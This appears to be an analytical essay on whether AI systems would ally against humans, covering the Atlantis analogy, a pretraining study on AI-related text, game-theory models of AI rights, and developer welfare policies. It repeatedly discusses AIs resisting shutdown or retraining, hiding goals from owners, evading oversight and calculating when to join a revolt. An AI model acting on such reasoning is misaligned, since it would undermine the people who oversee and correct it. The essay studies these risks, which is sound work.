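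Like Ruthenis, Kokotajlo appeals to colonial history. European powers fought each other constantly and still divided much of Africa, Asia and South America among themselves, often leaving their native allies out of the settlement. A member of a native tribe who expected to benefit from the laws that kept the peace among Europeans would have been badly mistaken. Kokotajlo thinks AIs might likewise be "competing with each other furiously" and still leave humans out of any deal.

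Hanson was willing to accept that AIs would become powerful, but he still doubted that they would naturally form a coalition against humans. Kokotajlo answered with an imaginary island called Atlantis, which European explorers discover in 1500. Its people have the technology of the ancient Greeks. Cliffs along the whole coast make an invasion impossible, so the Europeans have to trade peacefully. The Atlanteans buy European inventions and hire European workers, but their religion forbids them to learn a foreign language or understand European ideas. By 1800, Europeans outnumber them by 100 to 1 and run almost the whole economy.

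Kokotajlo thinks the Atlanteans should expect to lose their rights or their lives long before 1800, even though the Europeans came as servants and employees and the change was gradual. The ban on learning represents the difficulty humans would have in keeping up with AIs. The ban is important because real peoples who faced European expansion could in principle learn the newcomers' methods.

The Atlantis analogy is a good reply to the idea that humans would be safe because AIs start out working for them, but it is weaker evidence about how the sides would form. The Europeans on the island could have taken power as a united group, or the French and the English could have fought over it, each with some Atlantean followers. The Atlanteans would probably have lost their country either way. Kokotajlo himself thought it quite plausible that there would never be rival AI factions, since the AIs might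 be copies of one model or have similar values for other reasons. That would also be disastrous for humans, but the AIs would be a team with shared goals rather than an alliance of AIs that want different things.

### What could make "AI" a focal point

Kokotajlo also called an alliance of all the AIs a very natural focal point. This would be true only if each AI expected the others to see the same division. Three things might lead them to expect this.

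One thing AIs have in common is their legal status. Courts treat an AI as property, whoever built it and whatever its goals, so a protein AI and a trading AI fall into the same category. This doesn't establish that AIs would resent being owned. If some countries gave legal rights to certain AIs, the category would be less useful as a basis for an alliance, because an AI with a bank account and an enforceable contract would have something to lose that its potential allies did not.

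AIs might also share the risk of being shut down. At present, this risk is mostly separate for each company's AIs, because a company's staff can normally switch off only their own. The trading AI's owners, for example, pose little threat to the protein AI. A government order to shut down every advanced AI would threaten all of them for being AIs. An order that applied only to AIs that had failed an inspection would instead divide them, because those that had passed would have a reason to keep their distance from those that hadn't. Humans can therefore influence where the division falls through the rules they make, although an emergency might leave them no time to be selective.

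The third is what AIs learn about AIs from their training text, which includes fiction about machine uprisings and serious arguments that AIs will unite against humans. If every AI has trained on the same stories, each might expect the others to act like the AIs in them.

The results of *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* could come from a general reluctance to cause harm, so they don't establish that models already think of AIs as a group. If the models favored AIs, they would do less for a human in the same position, and if they favored their own developer, they would do less for a rival company's model. Any solidarity also seems uneven, since two Claude models were far more likely than the others to mention a cheating teammate's confession.

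### Training on stories about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether the text about AI in a model's training data affects how the model behaves. They trained four versions of a fairly small language model (6.9 billion parameters), changing only that text.

The first version trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI and text about evil non-human minds such as the computer HAL 9000, which removed about 9 per cent of the main training data. The other two versions trained on the ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. One version's documents described AIs that behaved badly in high-stakes situations, and the other's described AIs that behaved well. The documents were written as news articles, research papers, science fiction and summaries of film plots.

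The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. The misaligned answer was always tempting, for instance because it would help the AI avoid shutdown or gain resources. One question, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, was whether the model would design its successor to be loyal to its developers' goals or to its own. Articles and similar sources supplied 2,671 of the questions, and the invented documents covered situations like those. The other 1,503 came from textbooks, and the researchers wrote no documents about them.

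| What the model read about AI | Misaligned answers, article questions | Misaligned answers, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Very little | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI made the models more likely to choose misaligned answers, but extra stories about bad AIs had only a small effect, and none on the textbook questions. Stories about well-behaved AIs had a much larger effect, which carried over to situations the stories hadn't covered.

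These models had not yet had the further training that turns a language model into a useful assistant. Tice and colleagues say the test measures how a model predicts an AI assistant will behave. This makes the results especially relevant to focal points, which depend on what AIs expect one another to do.

In the earlier stag hunt, which needs three players out of five, an AI should join if it expects each of the others to join with a probability above 39 per cent. Suppose, for illustration, that AIs used the percentages from the article questions as the probability that each of the others would join a revolt. An AI that had read ordinary web text would put the chance of enough others joining at about 61 per cent, so it would join. One that had read very little about AI would put it at about 37 per cent and stay out. One that had read the stories of aligned AIs would put it at only about 4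 per cent. Moderate changes in what AIs expect could therefore determine whether a revolt seemed worth joining, even if their goals were the same.

However, none of the four models had to choose between other AIs and humans as groups. A model that chooses to avoid its own shutdown might be just as willing to sacrifice another AI as a person. The models were also far less capable than leading systems, and the researchers could afford to train each version only once.

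Tice and colleagues then trained all four models to be helpful and safe. When reminded to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model that had read ordinary text gave misaligned answers 34 per cent of the time, and the model that had read stories of aligned AIs did so 9 per cent of the time. But the model that had read extra stories about misaligned AIs now did better than the one that had read ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to correct. They didn't use the kind of reinforcement learning that leading developers rely on, so their results can't show how much of the effect would remain after it.

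Stories about AI uprisings could therefore give AIs a common expectation, but this evidence suggests they are a weak source of one, and developers can add other stories. Many of the documents about aligned AIs described an AI that considered a harmful action and decided against it. If future AIs all read such stories, and knew that the others had read them too, an AI considering proposing a revolt would have more reason to expect the others to refuse.

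## How humans treat AIs as a source of common grievance

AIs train on the same stories, and they also share a legal position, since the law lets owners alter or delete any of them. If this gave AIs with different jobs, such as protein research and trading, a shared grievance against humans, it could help explain why they would take the same side.

### Resentment and shared incentives

A grievance can be a feeling, such as the resentment an AI might have toward people who insulted it or forced it to work. But this would unite AIs against humanity only if many of them resented humans in general, rather than one cruel user or one company. Nobody knows whether AIs can feel anything. A model could also act resentfully without feeling resentment, because it had learned from human writing how mistreated people behave.

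A grievance can also come from incentives. The protein AI and the trading AI would both gain if people lost the power to delete them or change their goals, even if neither AI had any inner life.

Kinder treatment might reduce resentment but would do little to change the incentive, because an owner who treats the protein AI well can still delete it.

The shared incentive is also a weaker basis for an alliance than it seems, because each AI wants freedom for itself and may have no interest in freedom for AIs in general. Suppose the protein AI values its own freedom at 30 but would lose 5 if the trading AI were free too, because the two would compete for computers. A law that freed both would be worth 25 to it, while freedom for itself alone would be worth 30. Humans could therefore win it over by offering to free it and keep the trading AI as property. Roman slave owners similarly freed some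 slaves as a reward for good service and let others buy their freedom, so a slave could become free without depending on other slaves.

### The comparison with slave revolts

Guive Assadi doubts that AIs would attack humans just because the two groups are different. In *The case for AI property rights*, he points out that most divisions between groups never lead to war, and that wars of extermination usually come from irrational ideology or from threats that one side carries out to stay credible. He also thinks today's AIs don't have an alien culture, and says the values of most leading models seem closer to his own than the average person's do.

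He makes an exception for slavery. He argues that if humans deny rights to every AI, an alliance of AIs becomes a focal point, and an AI without property or recognised interests "has nothing to lose but its chains". He notes that slave revolts have led to indiscriminate massacres of free people. In the Third Servile War, which Spartacus led against Rome, the rebels crucified captured Roman citizens. In 1804 Jean-Jacques Dessalines, who became Haiti's first emperor, ordered the killing of all the French in Haiti.

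These examples support the idea that a shared legal status can unite people with little else in common. Spartacus's followers included Gauls, Germans and Thracians. But most slaves in history never joined a revolt on this scale, so shared status wasn't enough by itself. Slaves also wanted broadly similar lives once they were free, whereas the protein AI and the trading AI would want to use the same computers for different things.

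The events that led to the massacre in Haiti fit Assadi's argument better than the massacre alone does. Toussaint Louverture, who led many of the former slaves, fought for Spain against France until 1794. France abolished slavery in its colonies that year, which helped persuade him to change sides. In 1802 Napoleon sent an army to regain control of the colony, and France restored slavery in nearby Guadeloupe. Fear of losing their freedom turned the former slaves against France again, and the war that followed ended in Haiti's independence and Dessalines's order.

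### Why both sides would attack under present law

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein give a more formal version of the argument from incentives. Goldstein has also applied Fearon's theory of war to AI. The paper considers AIs that are at least partly misaligned, can predict how others will respond to them, and have some chance against humans but can't be sure of an easy victory.

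If an AI shares 40 per cent of a company's goals, the company gains by replacing it with one that shares 80 per cent. The old AI therefore expects the company to delete or retrain it, and has a reason to resist. If it resists, the police, the courts and perhaps the army will help the company. Salib and Goldstein point out that the company benefits from the shutdown, while everyone who might help the company shares the risk of retaliation. This is a good explanation of how a dispute with one company could turn into a dispute with humans in general.

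In their model, an attack by humans means shutting AIs down, retraining them or controlling them completely. An attack by AIs means anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their own goals. Both sides aim for a permanent result because an opponent that recovered could strike back.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
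| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The AIs do better by attacking whatever humans do. They get 1,000 instead of nothing if humans attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if humans leave them alone. The same is true for humans, so both sides attack and end up with 1,000 each, although both could have had 3,000 by holding back. Threatening to punish the AIs doesn't help, because they already expect humans to delete them.

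The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might describe the situation, including one in which each side would prefer peace if it could trust the other. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

The model can't be evidence for the alliance argument because it treats all AIs as a single player. Salib and Goldstein defend this by suggesting that the first AI of this kind might be the only one that matters, and that copies with identical goals would act as one if they could coordinate. But if the protein AI attacked alone, it might face both humans and the trading AI, and its attack could be worth much less than its value in the table. Present law unites humans in support of an AI's owner but does nothing similar to unite AIs.

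### Why a right not to be harmed is not enough

One apparent solution is to forbid people from deleting AIs or changing their goals without good reason, much as many countries forbid cruelty to animals. Owners could still make the AIs work for them almost all the time. Salib and Goldstein model this by letting humans exploit the AIs and letting the AIs obey.

| | Humans exploit the AIs | Humans leave the AIs alone |
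|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs obey | AIs 1,500, humans 3,500 | 3,000 each |

The right seems to work with these numbers, since AIs that expect exploitation obey because they get 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by attacking. But this peace depends on humans exploiting the AIs, because if humans left them alone, the AIs could get 5,000 by attacking. This odd result comes partly from how few options the model includes, since people who treated AIs well could still guard against an attack.

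More seriously, a small change in the payoffs can make this peace impossible. The AIs must get more than 1,000 to obey, and humans must get more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting them to leaving them alone. The two sides need more than 4,000 to divide, and in the table they have 5,000. If conflict were more destructive, and an unopposed attack yielded only 3,999, no version of the right could satisfy both sides.

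The AIs would also have to believe that the right would last. The right makes AIs better off only by making humans worse off, so humans would always have something to gain by withdrawing it, and they would gain more if the right were more generous.

### Contracts, property and lawsuits

Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who wrongfully harm them, which companies already have. An AI could then sell humans a new vaccine in return for time on their computers, and use that time to pursue its own goal.

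Ordinary trade between strangers can also be a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a buyer and a seller each get 3 if they trade and 1 if they don't, while a cheat gets 5 and leaves the other with nothing. Both would cheat, so they don't trade. If the victim can sue, and damages and legal costs reduce the cheat's payoff to 2, both do better by keeping the bargain.

A contract in which humans and AIs promised not to attack each other would be worthless, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce a contract to trade something, such as a vaccine, and the two sides can keep trading as long as neither attacks. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, each would have 5,001 after 1,667 trades, slightly more than it could win by attacking.

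This calculation treats a distant trade as being worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting the future would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but sometimes no number of trades would be enough. If each trade is worth 0.1 per cent less to an AI than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000. For peace to be worthwhile, an AI that traded once a day would have to value a trade a year away at more than about 80 per cent of a trade today. An AI that expected a 20 per cent chance each year that humans would take its rights away would discount future trades by about as much. The exact figures depend on the size of the trades, since larger ones would make peace worthwhile for less patient AIs, but the argument needs AIs that are patient and trust the arrangement to last.

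Even if trade is worth more than 5,000 to both sides, an AI that expects humans to attack still does better by attacking, because the two sides are then in a stag hunt. Salib and Goldstein think that granting AIs rights could make trade the focal point by showing them that humans intend to cooperate.

They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. The experiment is stronger evidence about causes because the researchers chose at random who could trade. But neither study involved a group that might soon stop needing the other.

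The rights would also let the protein AI make an enforceable contract with either humans or the trading AI, but no court would enforce a contract to overthrow humans. An AI that wanted a reliable deal would therefore have some reason to prefer a lawful one.

### Freedom as an alternative to deception

Matthew Barnett's December 2024 proposal to grant AIs freedom draws on Salib and Goldstein's argument but emphasizes honesty more. He expects the first misaligned AIs with long-term plans to be too weak to take over the world. Their owners could change or delete them at any time, so they would have to hide any goal that their owners disliked. Barnett thinks an AI could safely be open about such a goal if it owned itself and could spend its wages on pursuing it. He would still keep some controls on AIs. He also expects the policy to cost little if AIs are aligned, since an aligned AI could give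 its income to people.

In reply, Steven Byrnes compared this to ending burglary by handing our money to burglars so they don't have to sneak around. Whatever the law allows, he argued, some AIs will want something it forbids and will look for ways to get it secretly. He is right that rights wouldn't remove every reason to deceive, but an AI that could get most of what it wanted legally would have less to gain from deception and would have property to lose. The proposal is therefore more promising for AIs that are fairly easy to satisfy than for those that always want more.

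Assadi also argues that a company that had to pay its AIs wages would have a stronger commercial reason to solve alignment. It could recover the cost of training them only if they chose to pay it back, and only AIs that shared its goals would do so.

### When rights could make a revolt easier

Rights would give AIs more to lose from a revolt, but also more resources for one, since they could spend their wages on computers, weapons or political influence. In the earlier example, an AI that humans would keep using needed a 60 per cent chance of success to join a revolt. If rights raised the value of staying out from 2 to 5, it would need a 75 per cent chance. But if the AIs' new wealth also raised their chance of success from 50 to 80 per cent, the AI would join a revolt that it would have stayed out of without rights.

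Salib and Goldstein would limit this danger by making the rights conditional on AIs not using their wealth to become more able to harm humans. They also oppose giving AIs a right to improve themselves or broad rights to privacy, because people need to know how capable AIs are. Courts could fine an AI that broke the rules, but only if it owned something. They conclude that rights, if they make any difference, are more likely to reduce the risk than increase it. In their view, an AI that needed only money to become dangerous would already be hard to control, because it might get the money by persuading people to help it. That is a fair point about a very persuasive AI, but a legal income would still be easier to build up, and humans might take longer to notice the danger.

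In the podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Filan asked what would happen if an AI used the computer chips it received in a trade to prepare for war. Salib answered that people should be "medium worried". He accepted that the argument fails if both sides can foresee a date in the near future when trade will stop being worthwhile. Each would then want to attack first, so the peace could collapse long before that date.

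Humans might also revoke the rights, especially once AIs were rich. Salib and Goldstein mention Portugal, where the Inquisition targeted wealthy merchants suspected of secretly being Jewish and confiscated all their assets. Lenders couldn't recover money from imprisoned merchants, so foreigners became reluctant to do business with the Portuguese. But many governments respect the property of immigrants and foreign companies that can't vote, because very high taxes would drive away useful trade. AIs could rely on the same self-interest only while humans valued AIs' work more than they feared AIs' growing power.

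### What a very powerful coalition would still want from humans

A coalition of AIs that could take everything with almost no loss to itself would have little use for legal rights. Salib and Goldstein accept this, but they think AIs could become very capable before reaching that point, because the AIs might still want human workers.

Their reason is comparative advantage, which depends on what someone gives up to do a job. In their example, Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Alice is faster, but doing her own taxes would cost her $500 in lost earnings, so she hires Betty. Similarly, an AI that was better than humans at everything might pay them to look after its servers so that it could use its computing power for work it valued more.

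Whether this would happen depends on what the AI is short of. Humans are useful to an AI that is short of computer chips, because they don't need chips to live, but they are competitors if it is short of energy. Salib and Goldstein write that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to take the world's power supply and let humans starve.

Filan added that the wages AIs would be willing to pay might be too low for a person to live on, and that explaining a job to a human might take an AI more resources than doing it. Salib agreed that both could happen. Neither problem affects Assadi's argument, which doesn't depend on human labour.

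### Which copies count as one owner

The law would also have to decide who owned the property. If a million copies of the trading AI shared one bank account, a fine for one copy's theft would fall on all of them, and the thief would bear only a millionth of it. The fine might deter copies that shared a goal, but would hardly deter a copy that wanted money for itself.

If each copy had its own account, a copy that stole money could pass it to another copy before anyone caught the thief. It is also unclear who should own an AI's savings after developers retrain it. If the protein AI became a loyal assistant, the assistant might inherit the savings, or they might belong to an AI that no longer existed. Property rights would do little to protect the protein AI's goal if retraining could erase them.

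Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AIs a right to reproduce, because copying an AI is as easy as copying a file, and AIs with that right could soon far outnumber humans. Salib and Goldstein warn that if the copies coordinated easily, legal rights might stop giving them a reason to keep the peace. The likelihood of an alliance therefore depends partly on whether copies count as one owner or several. Treating all copies of an AI as one owner would create a few very large, united owners, while treating each copy as a separate owner would give the copies some reason to compete, but only if they had selfish goals.

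### Anthropic's policies and Suleyman's criticism

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has adopted some protections for AIs, though not the rights that Salib and Goldstein propose. On 8 October 2026 it announced a ban, effective 12 November, on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models. According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026), the company said the ban would apply only in extreme cases and would not cover ordinary frustration or dark creative themes. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Usage Policy Ban on 'Abusive or Cruel Behavior' Toward Claude AI* (2026) describes a debate over whether people should treat software like a person.

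*Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) reports that Anthropic enforces its ban on cruelty to Claude with a tool, introduced in August 2025, that lets a model end a conversation as a last resort. Anthropic hasn't published figures on how often models use it. The company is also examining whether AIs could have interests that deserve moral consideration, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 put the probability that it was conscious at 15 to 20 per cent. This is weak evidence of consciousness, because a model trained on human writing could give such an answer either way.

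In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists and to interview models before retiring them. It said it would record their preferences about future models but did not promise to act on those preferences.

The ban might matter if AIs can resent abuse. It does little about the shared incentive, because it restricts users and leaves Anthropic free to retrain its models. The promise to keep old models is more relevant to that incentive. An AI that expected humans to replace it needed only a 9 per cent chance of success to join a revolt. If trusting the promise raised the value it placed on being replaced from 0 to 2, it would need a 27 per cent chance. But a stored model isn't pursuing any goal, so the promise would be worth little to an AI that didn't expect anyone to run it again.

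Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, has publicly rejected the idea that AIs could be conscious, as Goa notes. He also opposes protecting model welfare, arguing that if developers tell models during training that their welfare matters, the models will become very hard to control. On this view, protecting model welfare could give AIs grievances, even though the policy is meant to prevent them.

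| Whose view | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Assadi | AIs without rights are more likely to treat all AIs as one side |
| Salib and Goldstein | Protection from harm won't reliably keep the peace, but rights to trade could |
| Barnett | AIs with a legal way to pursue their goals will be more open about them |
| Suleyman | Models that learn that their welfare matters will resist control more |

Very little evidence bears on these predictions. Courts don't let AIs own property, so nobody has seen an AI with its own wealth choose between trade and revolt. Salib and Goldstein cite tests in which models sometimes tried to evade oversight after learning that developers would replace them with models that had different goals. The tests suggest that replacement can be a motive, but they don't show that AIs would ally over it or that rights would change their behaviour. Suleyman's mechanism is plausible,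 because Tice and colleagues found that text about AI in a model's training data can change how it behaves. But their experiment compared stories about good and bad AIs, and didn't test what happens when a model learns that its welfare matters.

Suleyman and Barnett could both be right, because telling an AI that it has interests is different from giving it something to lose. Researchers could test the two separately by training one copy of a model on documents about the importance of its welfare and offering another copy a reliable payment for revealing an unwanted goal. They could then compare how each responds to a shutdown order with how an unchanged copy does.
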